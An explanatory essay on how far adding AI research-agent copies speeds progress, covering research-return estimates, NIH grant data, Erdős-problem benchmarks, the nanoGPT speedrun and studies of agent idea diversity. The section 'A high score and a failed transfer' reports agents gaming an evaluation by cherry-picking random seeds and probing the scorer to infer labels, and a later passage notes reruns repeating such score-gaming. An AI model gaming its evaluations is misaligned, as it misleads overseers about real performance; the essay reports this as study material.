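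An invented example with two sectors shows how this can happen. Suppose a 1% improvement in software raises the rate of software progress by 0.8% and the rate of chip progress by 0.4%. A 1% improvement in chips raises the rate of chip progress by 0.5% and the rate of software progress by 0.4%. Neither sector can sustain an acceleration alone, because a 1% improvement in its technology would have to raise its own rate of progress by more than 1%. But if software improves by 1% and chips by 0.7%, the rate of software progress rises by 1.08% and the rate of chip progress by 0.75%. Each rate rises by a larger percentage than its technology improved, so both sectors accelerate.

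In such a network, a company that has run out of good software problems could assign its next thousand copies to chip design. Their results might then make new software experiments affordable. In a simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and automating 5% of research elsewhere produces a singularity within six years. The model is a simple one fitted to trends in AI progress, and the links between real sectors may be weaker or slower. Chan and colleagues point out that a company can use better software almost at once, whereas better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction.

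### The same returns, different copies

Knowing $r$ exactly would not be enough to work out what the hundredth copy adds. The table below compares two hypothetical fields that each have an $r$ of 1.25.

| | λ = 0.5 and β = 0.4 | λ = 1 and β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Current progress with 10 times as many copies | 3.2 times as fast | 10 times as fast |
| Current progress with 1,000 times as many copies | 32 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast |
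| What the last copy adds, compared with the average | Half | The same |
| Percentage growth after technology doubles, with the same number of copies | 24% lower | 43% lower |
| Percentage growth after technology doubles, with twice as many copies | 7% higher | 15% higher |

In the field on the left, extra copies add much less because they duplicate work or take on worse projects, but ideas get harder to find only slowly. In the field on the right, copies don't reduce one another's contribution at all, but each advance makes the next much harder. Progress accelerates in both fields once software progress supplies the researchers. The difference would still matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to run ten times as many copies tomorrow, because each copy's immediate contribution would fall only in the field on the left.

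Data from steady growth cannot distinguish the two. If the workforce grew by 10% a year and technology by 12.5%, both pairs of exponents would fit perfectly. Ho and Whitfill estimate $\lambda$ and $\beta$ separately, but such estimates have to rely on departures from steady growth, and the available measures of researchers and software quality are poor.

### What human data can say about copies

Researcher dilution makes human estimates of $\lambda$ too low for copies, while the variety of human minds may make them too high. To compare the two effects, suppose that doubling a human workforce makes progress 1.5 times as fast, so that $\lambda$ measured by headcount is 0.58. If the recruits were weaker and total ability rose by only 80%, $\lambda$ for researchers of equal ability would be 0.69. Doubling a workforce of equally able researchers, with no loss of variety, would then make progress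 about 1.61 times as fast.

But copies might repeat each other's work more than people do. If this reduced the 61% gain by a tenth, their $\lambda$ would be about 0.63, still higher than the human figure. If it reduced the gain by 40%, their $\lambda$ would be about 0.45, which is lower.

Researcher dilution also affects $r$. *Efficiency vs Capability* gets an $r$ of 1.07 by dividing efficiency growth of 0.92 by staff growth of 0.86 (both on a logarithmic scale). If the average ability of laboratory staff had fallen by 10% a year, effective research labour would have grown by only about 0.75, and $r$ would be about 1.22. Such a correction is plausible because Ekerdt and Wu find that much of the historical decline in research productivity comes from weaker recruits, but their result does not give the size of the correction for AI laboratories.

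Researchers are also hard to count. Ho and Whitfill counted the people publishing papers in a field. Chan and colleagues warn that a narrow definition of the field leaves out people elsewhere whose work contributed to it, while a broad one includes people whose work did not. Either choice can distort $r$ if the two groups grew at different rates.

Computing power also grew rapidly throughout the period. Some software improvements work much better in large models than in small ones, so part of the apparent software progress may have depended on more chips. Chan and colleagues expect this to bias $r$ upwards. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, so the true value could be higher. All the estimates would also have to hold for a workforce growing far faster than any economists have data on.

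### The 15% threshold

Cunningham and colleagues used the capabilities of actual models to derive their threshold of 15% higher research productivity per index point and their estimate of about 9%. They start by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both tripled each year, which makes $r$ equal to 1.

They then use the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The index rises by about 6.5 points whenever training compute grows by a factor of 2.7, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. A 1% gain in efficiency therefore adds about 0.065 points. For the loop to sustain itself, that increase must raise research effort by at least 1%, or roughly 15% per point.

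The 9% comes from comparing two models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released alongside its coding agent in February 2025. Studies from that time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive. More recently, engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold gain, which is about 9% for each of the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues say the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be about 2% to 4% per point. Reaching the 15% threshold would have required a more than ninefold gain over the 16 points.

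The threshold is less certain than the comparison suggests. Cunningham and colleagues cite several estimates of algorithmic progress, and changing that input alone changes the answer.

| Yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Research gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

With the fastest estimate, even a gain of 9% per point would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration, so it is hard to rule one out from the calibration alone.

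Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that they have almost no direct evidence on how capability gains affect research effort and that their model may be wrong. They expect the effect to grow because they think the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Research inputs may also be changing too quickly for the steady-growth assumption to hold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

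The paper also gives a way to compare better models with additional copies. Older estimates of the trade-off between training and running a model imply that a one-point gain on the index is worth about as much as 16% to 35% more copies. At that rate, the loop would reach the threshold only if a laboratory spent at least half its research budget on running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues caution that these estimates are out of date and combine studies of different tasks and models.

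### Experiments that could separate the exponents

Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, argue that better experiments would now be more useful than further analysis of historical data. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. They also propose testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones, and measuring how much software progress comes from better data. These experiments would help show whether chips or data limit progress, but they would not by themselves separate $\lambda$ from $\beta$.

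Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for the same period, which comes closer because it varies the number of researchers directly. With the exponents from the earlier table, ten times as many agents would make progress either 3.2 or 10 times as fast. To estimate $\beta$, an experimenter could keep the group size fixed and start from more or less advanced versions of the same software. Starting from software twice as efficient would reduce the group's percentage growth by either 24% or 43%. The runs would have to be short, because a large group could quickly use up the easy improvements, which would make $\lambda$ look lower than it is.

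Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of both labour and computing power. This would be expensive with human researchers, so they suggest using AI agents instead. An even cheaper option would be for a company to ask its research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

The main objection to experiments with agents is that today's agents may not resemble the systems that would fully automate research. Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. Agents working in parallel might also do well on a problem with a quick, reliable score but struggle to choose worthwhile problems. One critic of Ho and Whitfill's proposal would rather study what prevents AI from taking over real research tasks, such as its difficulty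 learning from few examples or continuing to learn on the job.

A low $\lambda$ for current agents could therefore reflect shared blind spots that developers later remove, and a high one could reflect a problem that is unusually easy to divide. Repeating the experiment with each new generation of models, on problems that agents must choose as well as solve, would show whether extra copies become more valuable as models improve.

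## How steeply quality falls down a list of problems

If each project on Ava's list is worth 20% less than the one before, the tenth copy adds only 13% of what the first did. If each is worth 2% less, the tenth copy still adds 83%, and the value added doesn't fall to about 13% until the hundredth copy. To find out which rate is closer to the truth, someone would have to rank projects before work starts, carry them all out and compare the results. Research funders come close to doing this every year.

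### Grants ranked in advance

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, has panels of experts score grant applications. It converts the scores into percentiles, with 0 as the best, and generally funds from the top of the list until the money runs out. In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha compared these percentiles with the later output of 137,215 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. All were R01 grants, the agency's standard award for a research project.

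Among grants that the same panel reviewed in the same year, those scored about ten percentile points worse had 19.6% fewer citations and 8.8% fewer publications. Some of that gap could reflect researcher dilution, because strong applicants may get good scores and publish well whatever they propose. When Li and Agha controlled for each applicant's publications, citations, experience, earlier grants and institution, the gap narrowed to 14.8% for citations and 7.3% for publications. The remaining gap is closer to a pure project effect, although reviewers may also notice ability that a CV doesn't reveal.

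Citations fall gently, by about 1.6% per percentile point. If the NIH funded the best tenth of its applications and then doubled the number of grants, each grant in the second tenth would bring about 85% as many citations as one in the first. If citations measured progress, $\lambda$ would be about 0.89.

The decline is steeper for exceptional work. The same ten-point drop was associated with 22.1% fewer papers among the most cited 0.1% of their year. Most of that loss happens at the top of the ranking. Grants near the 0th percentile each produced about 0.05 more of these papers than grants near the 10th, as many as the average grant produced in total. The difference between the 20th and 30th percentiles was only 0.0004. If a field advances mainly through rare breakthroughs, quality may fall sharply from the first batch of projects to the second, but hardly at all from the second to the third.

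Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with a percentile of 20 or better, since the NIH now seldom funds applications with worse scores. Within this group, the percentile explained only about 1% of the variation in output. A grant with above-median citations had a better score than one with below-median citations about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a percentile of zero, 17% produced no citations at all. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the best fifth of applications and let the agency choose among them at random.

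These results are more compatible than they seem, because a score can be a poor guide to any one grant and still predict the average of thousands. Fang and colleagues also found that citations fell by 9.6 for each percentile point by which a grant's score was worse. Over ten points that is 96 citations, about a third of the full sample's average of 291. (They did not adjust for year or applicant, which may explain why their slope is steeper than Li and Agha's.) However, funding may explain part of the difference in citations, since better-scored grants also received larger budgets. Another analysis of NIH grants found no link between percentile and the number of highly cited papers per million dollars.

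A gentle slope could mean that the projects are about equally good, or that reviewers can't tell which are better. Judged by citations, the projects were not equally good. The median grant brought 116 citations and the average grant 291, which means that a minority of grants brought most of the citations. If citations follow a lognormal distribution (a common skewed distribution) with this median and average, the tenth of grants that a perfect forecaster ranked highest would account for about 53% of all citations, and the next tenth for about 17%. A grant in the second tenth would then be worth about 31% as much as one in the first, on average, compared with 85% under the reviewers' ranking. The 31% probably understates the relative quality of the second tenth, because some of the variation in citations comes from differences between fields and years, and from luck.

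As with Ava's list, how steeply project quality would fall for a company depends on how well it can rank its projects. If it ranks them about as well as NIH reviewers do, its later copies get projects almost as good as the early ones, partly because the early projects weren't especially well chosen.

### Just below the funding line

Li and Agha could follow only grants that the NIH funded, but a sudden budget increase later let the agency fund some that would otherwise have missed out. The US stimulus act of 2009 gave it $10.4 billion to spend within two years, and it spent part of this on proposals that reviewers had already judged worthwhile but that it had been unable to afford. NHLBI, the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, planned to fund R01 applications between the 15.1 and 25.0 percentiles. These nearly fit the definition of a marginal project, since people worked on them only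 because more money arrived.

Park, Lee and Kim (2014), in *Project Selection in NIH*, compared 2,790 of these stimulus projects with 9,866 regular ones that had answered the same funding calls. They measured each project's impact by its most cited paper. The stimulus projects had 9.9% fewer citations per project and 13.8% fewer per dollar. They were 2.2 percentage points less likely to produce a paper in the top 5%, but no more likely to produce nothing. As in Li and Agha's data, the later projects fell short mainly in their best results.

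The gap almost disappeared when Park and colleagues controlled for project and team characteristics, including team size, recent grant money and the institution's record. That suggests much of the gap came from the researchers. If so, equally able copies would lose even less by moving down the list. But Park and colleagues measured team size from the author lists of the resulting papers, and a project that goes well may attract more co-authors. Controlling for team size could therefore hide a real difference in project quality.

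Other comparisons found no clear gap. One, limited to R01 grants, found a median citation impact per million dollars of 2.15 for stimulus grants and 2.03 for regular ones, a difference well within the margin of error. Gowder, writing for the innovation policy organisation SSTI, describes a similar result for NIH awards to small businesses, though that comparison included only 19 stimulus awards and 479 regular ones.

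All this evidence covers only a short part of the list. The NIH rarely funds applications from the bottom half, so nobody knows what most of them would have achieved. About 1% of the grants in Li and Agha's sample had percentiles worse than 50. These did better than their scores predicted, but programme officers had picked them out as exceptions, so they aren't representative of the other applications in the bottom half.

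### How many ideas a problem holds

The grant data also contain no information about proposals that nobody wrote. Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, tried to estimate how many distinct ideas there are to find by looking at how often people searching separately came up with the same one. Such duplicates are more common when there are fewer ideas to find.

Suppose 300 people each submit one idea, and each is equally likely to think of any of $M$ possible ideas. The 300 submissions form 44,850 pairs, and each pair matches with probability $1/M$. If 45 pairs match, we can estimate that $M$ is about 1,000. In reality, some ideas occur to people more readily than others, which produces extra matches, so this simple calculation would underestimate $M$.

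*Opportunity Spaces in Innovation* draws on 1,368 ideas in five data sets. Kornish and Ulrich estimated that the most narrowly defined domain contains about 1,000 distinct ideas and the broader ones more than 2,000. If all 1,000 were equally likely to occur to people, a hundred independent searchers with one idea each would find about 95 of them, and ten thousand would find practically all. A narrow problem could therefore occupy a hundred AI copies, but most of ten thousand copies would find nothing new.

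Kornish and Ulrich also found that ideas resembling many others tended to be more valuable, and that the most unusual ideas were not generally the best. This is a reason to expect quality to fall as a search goes on, because searchers find the common ideas early. The new ideas they find later will more often be unusual ones, which are worth less on average, though a rare idea can still be the best of all.

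### The Erdős problems

People and AI systems can be compared directly on a list of problems posed by the twentieth-century mathematician Paul Erdős. He posed hundreds, some famous and others almost forgotten. According to Quanta Magazine, the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them for his own use in early 2023 and put them on a website that he thought perhaps nobody else would visit.

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) reports that the website listed 1,105 problems on 31 October 2025, of which 685 were open. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives figures of 1,217 and 652 for 1 September 2026. The number of solved problems therefore rose by 145 in ten months, from 420 to 565. AI accounts for only part of this increase, because people solved some of the problems and others already had solutions when Bloom added them to the list. *Erdős problems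 in the AI era*, an online tracker, shows the solved share rising from 35.5% to 47.2% since its first snapshot, but does not show how much of the rise is due to AI.

Many of the early successes came from literature searches. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president of science, claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten previously unsolved Erdős problems (SiliconANGLE, 2026). *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* reports that the model found published solutions to ten problems that the Erdős problems website had not marked as solved. This was useful because mathematicians had wasted time on problems that others had already solved. But problems with forgotten solutions are about the easiest open problems for a system that has read the literature.

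The first autonomous AI solution to an Erdős problem confirmed by the mathematician Terence Tao dates from 4 January 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem* reports that AI attempts recorded in a database had success rates of 1% to 2% at the time, with most successes on the easier problems. Tao warned that people publicise successes and rarely publish failures.

*From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in formal mathematics, describes a more systematic attempt, in which a team had an AI system screen 700 conjectures that the website labelled open and experts checked the promising answers. The team counted 13 problems as settled, but eight already had solutions in the literature and the other five seemed new. According to the survey, 13 out of 700 should not be treated as a success rate, because the website's "open" label is unreliable and finding an existing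 proof is different from inventing one. The survey's wider tally of AI activity up to July 2026 includes at least 77 literature searches and 116 collaborations between people and AI. In about 60 further cases, people did little of the work, but comparable results already existed in the literature.

In May 2026, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus solved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, using a few hundred dollars' worth of computing, according to The Indian Express' *Google DeepMind claims AI progress*. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) found in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements belonged to seven problems, because some problems had several parts or variants, and that only four of the seven were unambiguously resolved.

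Tao, quoted by Cunningham and Shetty, said that AI has been very good at exploring the long tail of problems and "knocking off the easiest". He counted about fifty problems solved with AI help and six hundred still to go. He compared AI tools to machines let loose in a mountain range that can jump two metres, higher than any person. The machines soon clear all the low walls, but they are bad at making the partial progress that people rely on to climb the high ones.

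Bloom largely agrees about the early solutions. Many of the problems that AI solved had been obscure until his website made them popular, and could be solved with straightforward changes to well-known techniques. He makes an exception for three famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026. AI mostly solved the easiest problems first, but not in strict order of difficulty.

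### Sixty-eight hard ones

Announced solutions are a poor measure of how steeply quality falls because nobody knows how many problems AI systems attempted or how much the attempts cost. Adamczewski, of Epoch AI, and Bloom fixed both in advance. Bloom chose problems that he considered among the most difficult and interesting of the 652 still open, each important enough that a human solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. They wrote these as 68 conjectures in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs. Five AI models then had one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours of working time.

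A prerelease version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. The other four models, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, resolved none. At $300 per attempt, the 68 attempts cost roughly $20,000, or about $10,000 for each of Astra's solutions.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra further attempts, often with larger budgets. These attempts were less systematic, but they are rare evidence of what happens when copies of one model return to the same list of problems.

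| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Across all attempts, Astra resolved five conjectures for more than $220,000. The additional $200,000 or so therefore bought three more solutions at over $60,000 each, more than six times the original price. This understates the cost of each new solution, because the later attempts added only problems 548 and 571. Astra had already disproved problem 1 during the first run, when a pricing error gave it a larger budget than intended, but Adamczewski and Bloom did not count that solution towards its score because it cost $405.

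The successes were also concentrated in a few problems. Fourteen of the 192 attempts in the table succeeded, and ten of those were on two problems. If every attempt had been equally likely to succeed, the fourteen successes would have been spread over roughly a dozen problems. Astra's success rate fell sharply across the list, from two problems it solved every time, to a few it sometimes solved, to many it never solved despite repeated attempts.

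The scoring may explain part of the cliff. An attempt counts only if it ends in a complete Lean proof, and writing one can take far more work than finding the argument. OpenAI's written disproof of the unit distance conjecture took 18 pages, while a later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to build up a deep result that Lean's library lacked. Astra may have been able to find arguments for some of the 56 unsolved problems but not to formalize them within its budget. Also, two of the three extra solutions were to problems on which most attempts failed, so a tenth or twentieth attempt might have solved others.

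Bloom's judgement also only partly predicted which problems would be hard for Astra. He chose all 68 because they seemed difficult, yet Astra solved one for only $47. It also solved Problem 1, which dates from 1931 and is probably the oldest Erdős problem that was still open, but left dozens of newer ones unsolved. As with the NIH grants, experts could identify a good group of problems but could not rank the problems within it. A company that assigned copies from the top of Bloom's list would not have started with the solvable problems.

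Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in OpenAI's October release of over 700 proofs. Astra's results in September had suggested that spending far more would produce only a few more solutions. A better model, a larger budget or both could explain the jump, and Epoch AI's count also includes solutions by people. The September comparison is clearer evidence that a new model changes which problems are easy, because all five models had the same limit and only the newest solved any.

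None of this shows whether mathematics as a whole is running out of good problems. Bloom's list grew by 112 entries in ten months, but most of these were questions that already existed. Unlike a fixed set of 68 problems, a field can also produce new questions from its own results. Other people had already posed every problem on the list, and Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark tests whether AI can solve problems, not find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that discovering the statements of crucial lemmas is often much harder than proving them.

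### Small gains on one program

AI researchers usually don't know which changes will be improvements until they try them. In Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch experiment of March 2026, an agent edited the training code of a small language model and tested each change with a run of about five minutes on one chip. Cunningham and Shetty report that in two days the agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together made training about 11% faster.

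That is one useful change in every 35, and each reduced training time by a little over half a percent on average. Most were adjustments such as retuning the constants in the optimizer, the procedure that updates the model's parameters. Some only changed the random seed, the number that determines the random choices in a run, so those gains may have been luck. Karpathy nevertheless said that the improvements were real, that he had not found them himself, and that they added up. The totals don't show how steeply quality fell, because they don't separate the gains from the first hundred attempts from those of the last hundred. They do show that an agent can be wrong 97% of the time and still make progress when a test takes five minutes. The same success rate would be useless if each test took a week and most of a company's chips.

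The nanoGPT speedrun is a better source for estimating the slope. It is a public competition to train a language model to the standard of GPT-2 as quickly as possible, and all its past records are public. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 77 records cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. The average record cut it by about 4.4%, but individual improvements varied widely.

| Change | Source | Reduction in training time |
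|---|---|---|
| Two known techniques added together | People | 32% |
| FlexAttention, borrowed from another project | People | 30% |
| Muon, a new optimizer | People | 21% |
| Skip connections adapted from image processing | People | 8% |
| A newer version of PyTorch, the underlying software | People | 8% |
| Faster library calls in place of Python loops | AI | 1.2% |
| Two chip operations combined into one | AI | 0.9% |

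The AI contributions are small, but they came after people had found many of the largest gains. An agent that had entered in May 2024 might have found some of those, particularly the ones that only required importing a known technique. Agents have made larger improvements elsewhere. Google's AlphaEvolve made an important part of the training code for its Gemini models 23% faster, and a system called TTT-Discover beat the best human version of another chip program by more than 15%.

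The record time fell to 7.2 minutes by November 2024, halving about every two and a quarter months. From then until April 2026 it halved about every seven months, so proportional progress was about a third as fast. If the competition attracted more contributors over time, progress per person fell even more steeply.

The decline was uneven, because large ideas kept appearing among the small ones. Muon came from original research on the speedrun's own code, five months after the start. Later records built on the skip connections, so one discovery led to others. In January 2026, after a year and a half of competition, people were still contributing new designs for attention, the mechanism a language model uses to relate words to one another.

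The record times also leave out much of the value of some of these ideas. Muon counts as a 21% improvement on one small model, just as it would if it worked on no other model. Developers have since adopted it widely, including for Kimi K2, a trillion-parameter model.

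## How much AI agents duplicate, and what reduces it

A long list of good problems keeps extra copies of an AI agent useful only if the copies work on different problems. Nine hypothetical agents choosing among eleven approaches would cover about six if they had no favourite, and about four if they all leaned towards the same one. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported an Anthropic experiment with very similar numbers. The researchers gave one research problem to teams of nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 and sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families.

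### Nine agents and a weak teacher

The agents had to train a strong model using only the judgements of a much weaker one. This imitates a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The weak model, with half a billion parameters, judged which of two chat replies was better. The agents then used these unreliable labels to train a model with four billion parameters. Their score was the share of the performance gap that they recovered:

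$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{trained model} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{same model with correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

For example, if the weak teacher is right 60% of the time and correct labels would bring the strong model to 80%, a model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.5.

Two of the authors spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, with 800 hours of agent work that cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace but could post findings to a shared forum and copy other agents' code. The comparison with people is loose because the two authors only adjusted existing methods, while the agents were free to invent new ones.

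The comparison between two teams of agents is more relevant to duplication. In the directed team, which scored 0.97, each agent started with a different and deliberately vague suggestion, such as using interpretability tools (which examine a model's inner workings) or giving some training examples more weight. The undirected team, which received no suggestions, improved more slowly and finished with a lower score. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), it still scored almost triple the human baseline, which works out to a little under 0.69.

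So nine agents without directions made at most 62% of the directed team's improvement on the human score. A sentence or so of guidance per agent made up the difference without adding agents. However, Wen and colleagues ran only one team of each kind, so luck may explain some of the gap. They also didn't run one agent alone for comparison, so we can't tell from the experiment how much the ninth agent added to either team.

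### How varied the ideas were

To measure idea diversity, which is how many distinct approaches a group pursues at a given time, Wen and colleagues had Claude assign every idea to one of the eleven families. These included self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions, as well as data filtering and combining several models. They then calculated the Shannon entropy of the team's ideas at each point in the run. If $p_i$ is the share of agents working in family $i$, the entropy in bits is

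$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 bits if all nine agents work in one family and about 3.2 bits if they work in nine different ones. The number of equally popular families that would give the same entropy is $2^H$. If five agents choose self-training and the other four each choose a different family, the entropy is 1.9 bits. The team then uses five families but is only as varied as one spread evenly over 3.7.

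The undirected agents soon concentrated on a few families, particularly self-training, while the directed agents stayed spread out. We would expect this if copies of a model tend towards the same approach. The tendency also seems weak enough for a vague suggestion to overcome.

More detailed guidance worked much worse. Wen and colleagues had Claude write a large pool of specific ideas in advance for the agents. The ideas clustered heavily in the same few families, and extra rounds of sampling and debate only partly corrected this. Many ideas also sounded sensible but failed in practice, and agents committed to them wasted computing power they would otherwise have redirected. Making every agent follow a fixed workflow also hurt, because agents left to themselves would run a small test before a full one. These observations come from development runs rather than a controlled comparison, but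 they suggest that a planner should point agents in different directions without telling them exactly what to do.

### A high score and a failed transfer

The agents could submit answers for scoring as often as they liked, and some abused this. They trained many versions of a model that differed only in their random seed and kept the one that scored highest. They also found that they could work out a correct label by changing one answer and seeing whether the score rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. But unlimited scoring also gives honest agents many chances to benefit from luck, so 0.97 probably overstates how good the best method is.

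That method did transfer to two new datasets, scoring 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on computer code. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but worsened the results on code. A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using the systems Anthropic uses to train its commercial models, improved the score by half a point, which was within the margin of error.

The trial apparently did not test the agents' best method. Anthropic's summary describes the method used as their most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. They suspect that they did not get a strong enough signal from the larger model, and they tried only one simple way of doing so. They also acknowledge that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the specific models and data used to develop them. A varied team may find more of these features than a uniform one, and part of its advantage would then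 disappear outside the experiment.

### When human ideas made no difference

A larger study in August 2026 found no benefit from giving agents different starting points. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents to remove faults such as deception and flattery from small open models. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one chip. A method's score was the fraction of the gap to a perfect result that it closed, averaged over several benchmarks in a way that rewarded improving all of them.

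Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers contributed 30 ideas for fixing seven of the faults. Chen, Wen and Kirchner started 30 runs, each from one of these ideas, and another 30 on the same faults with no human idea. The two sets of runs reached similar scores.

They also tested whether a team benefits from several ideas at once. The fault here was a weakness to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful. Seven teams received no human idea, seven received one idea shared by all five agents, and seven received a different idea for each agent. The average scores were too close to show a difference between the groups, though the teams with no human idea scored slightly higher.

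The different ideas made the teams' methods more varied at first. These teams began at 1.9 bits, equivalent to about 3.7 equally popular families of methods, while teams with one shared idea began at 1.5 bits, or about 2.8 families. The maximum was 3 bits, for eight equally popular families. The difference vanished within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the runs all the teams were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families.

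Agents working on the other faults also settled on a favourite kind of training for each. On flattery, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-flattering answers, and on power-seeking, 95% trained it to prefer one response over another. The favourite usually came from the dominant research literature on that fault. But on two of the ten faults, the agents switched to a different kind of training about halfway through, once that kind had started to get better results.

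Whole teams of agents can also repeat each other. When researchers have rerun an automated project from scratch, the new team has tended to arrive at the same strategies as the original, and the same ways of gaming the score. On one open-ended writing task, both teams chose the same unusual statistic as their main evidence, even though the new team used a different Claude model and ran for more than twice as long. There have been few such reruns, but they suggest that a company would gain little variety by starting the same team again.

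### How both results can hold

The April directions kept the agents apart, but the August ideas did so only briefly. The August study shows that different starting points don't always produce lasting variety, but it doesn't show what lasting variety would have achieved. It isn't clear why the separation lasted only in April. In August, the instructions allowed each agent to abandon its human idea for a clearly better one, and a leaderboard showed which methods were winning. Seeing other agents' results may not explain the difference, though, because the April agents could also read one another's findings.

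The value of variety also depends on how good the agents' favourite family of methods is. Suppose a neglected family can reach a score of 0.97. If the favourite can reach 0.69, spreading out could gain 0.28. If the favourite can reach 0.95, spreading out could gain only 0.02, and agents would lose time on worse methods. Self-training seems to have been a poor favourite on the April problem. On jailbreaks, the agents may have converged because they had found a family as good as any other, which would be a sensible use of their time.

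A further test supports this explanation. Chen, Wen and Kirchner reran the work on flattery and power-seeking, but let agents train a method only if an AI judge with web access found it sufficiently surprising. The novelty of the winning methods rose from about 40 to 65 on a 100-point scale. On the main score, they beat the usual methods on flattery and roughly matched them on power-seeking. In a separate audit using simulated conversations, however, the novel method was much safer on power-seeking and worse on flattery. Whether avoiding the usual methods led to something better therefore depended on the problem.

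The August study is stronger statistically because it ran seven teams of each kind, while the April study ran one of each. Chen, Wen and Kirchner also found that scores could vary a good deal between runs of the same set-up. When they removed the shared forum from one team, its score fell from 23.3% to 17.1%, but they treat this drop as only suggestive because repeated runs differed by more. If scores on the April problem varied as much, the directions may have helped less than they appeared to.

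Assigned directions probably help when they keep agents on different approaches and the approach most of them would otherwise choose is a poor one. A company usually won't know in advance whether that approach is poor. But vague directions take almost no effort to write, so it makes sense to assign them anyway, at least until one approach is clearly ahead in the results.

### Groups that write together

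Discussion can make agents' ideas more alike. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) had groups of agents, mostly using the model DeepSeek-V3, write over 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics. In each session, a group discussed a topic and agreed on one proposal. The researchers ran 50 sessions per topic for each group arrangement and estimated the effective number of distinct ideas among the proposals. Human experts who judged which of two sets of proposals was more varied agreed with this measure 87% of the time.

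As groups grew from three agents to seven, the number of distinct ideas per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47. Multiplying by group size gives about 3.1 and 3.3 distinct ideas, so the total hardly changed. Chen, Tong and colleagues conclude that new agents increasingly overlap with those already there. But each session produced one proposal regardless of group size, so seven agents had no more opportunities to present different ideas than three did. The result suggests that adding agents to a discussion does little to vary its conclusion, but we can't tell from it how many ideas the seven would have had if each had written its own proposal.

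Giving the agents distinct expert roles did not help either. Groups of experts from different fields produced the least varied proposals, scoring 4.65 for variety, while leaderless groups of early-career researchers scored 8.08. An AI judge rated the experts' proposals somewhat higher, at 8.50 out of 10 against 7.88. When everyone spoke as equals, senior researchers produced more varied proposals than junior ones, so expertise alone was not the cause. Chen, Tong and colleagues blame the combination of expertise and hierarchy, which they say encourages agents to agree on something safe.

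Ideas were more varied when agents discussed them after each had written down its own without seeing anyone else's, which gave the group the most variety at the start. Splitting the agents into subgroups also made the ideas more varied, and kept the agents criticising one another's ideas for longer. A company could easily do either with copies of a model. But groups of GPT-5.1 agents stayed within a narrow range of ideas under every arrangement tested, so some of the sameness comes from the model itself.

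### Two different agents against sixteen copies

If using one model limits variety, a team can use several. In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested teams of 2 to 16 agents on questions from seven benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and medicine. The agents either voted on the answer or debated it. Teams of identical agents stopped improving at about four members. The table shows how many agents a more varied team needed to match 16 identical ones.

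| How the agents differed | Agents needed when voting | Agents needed when debating | Best accuracy when voting, at any team size |
|---|---|---|---|
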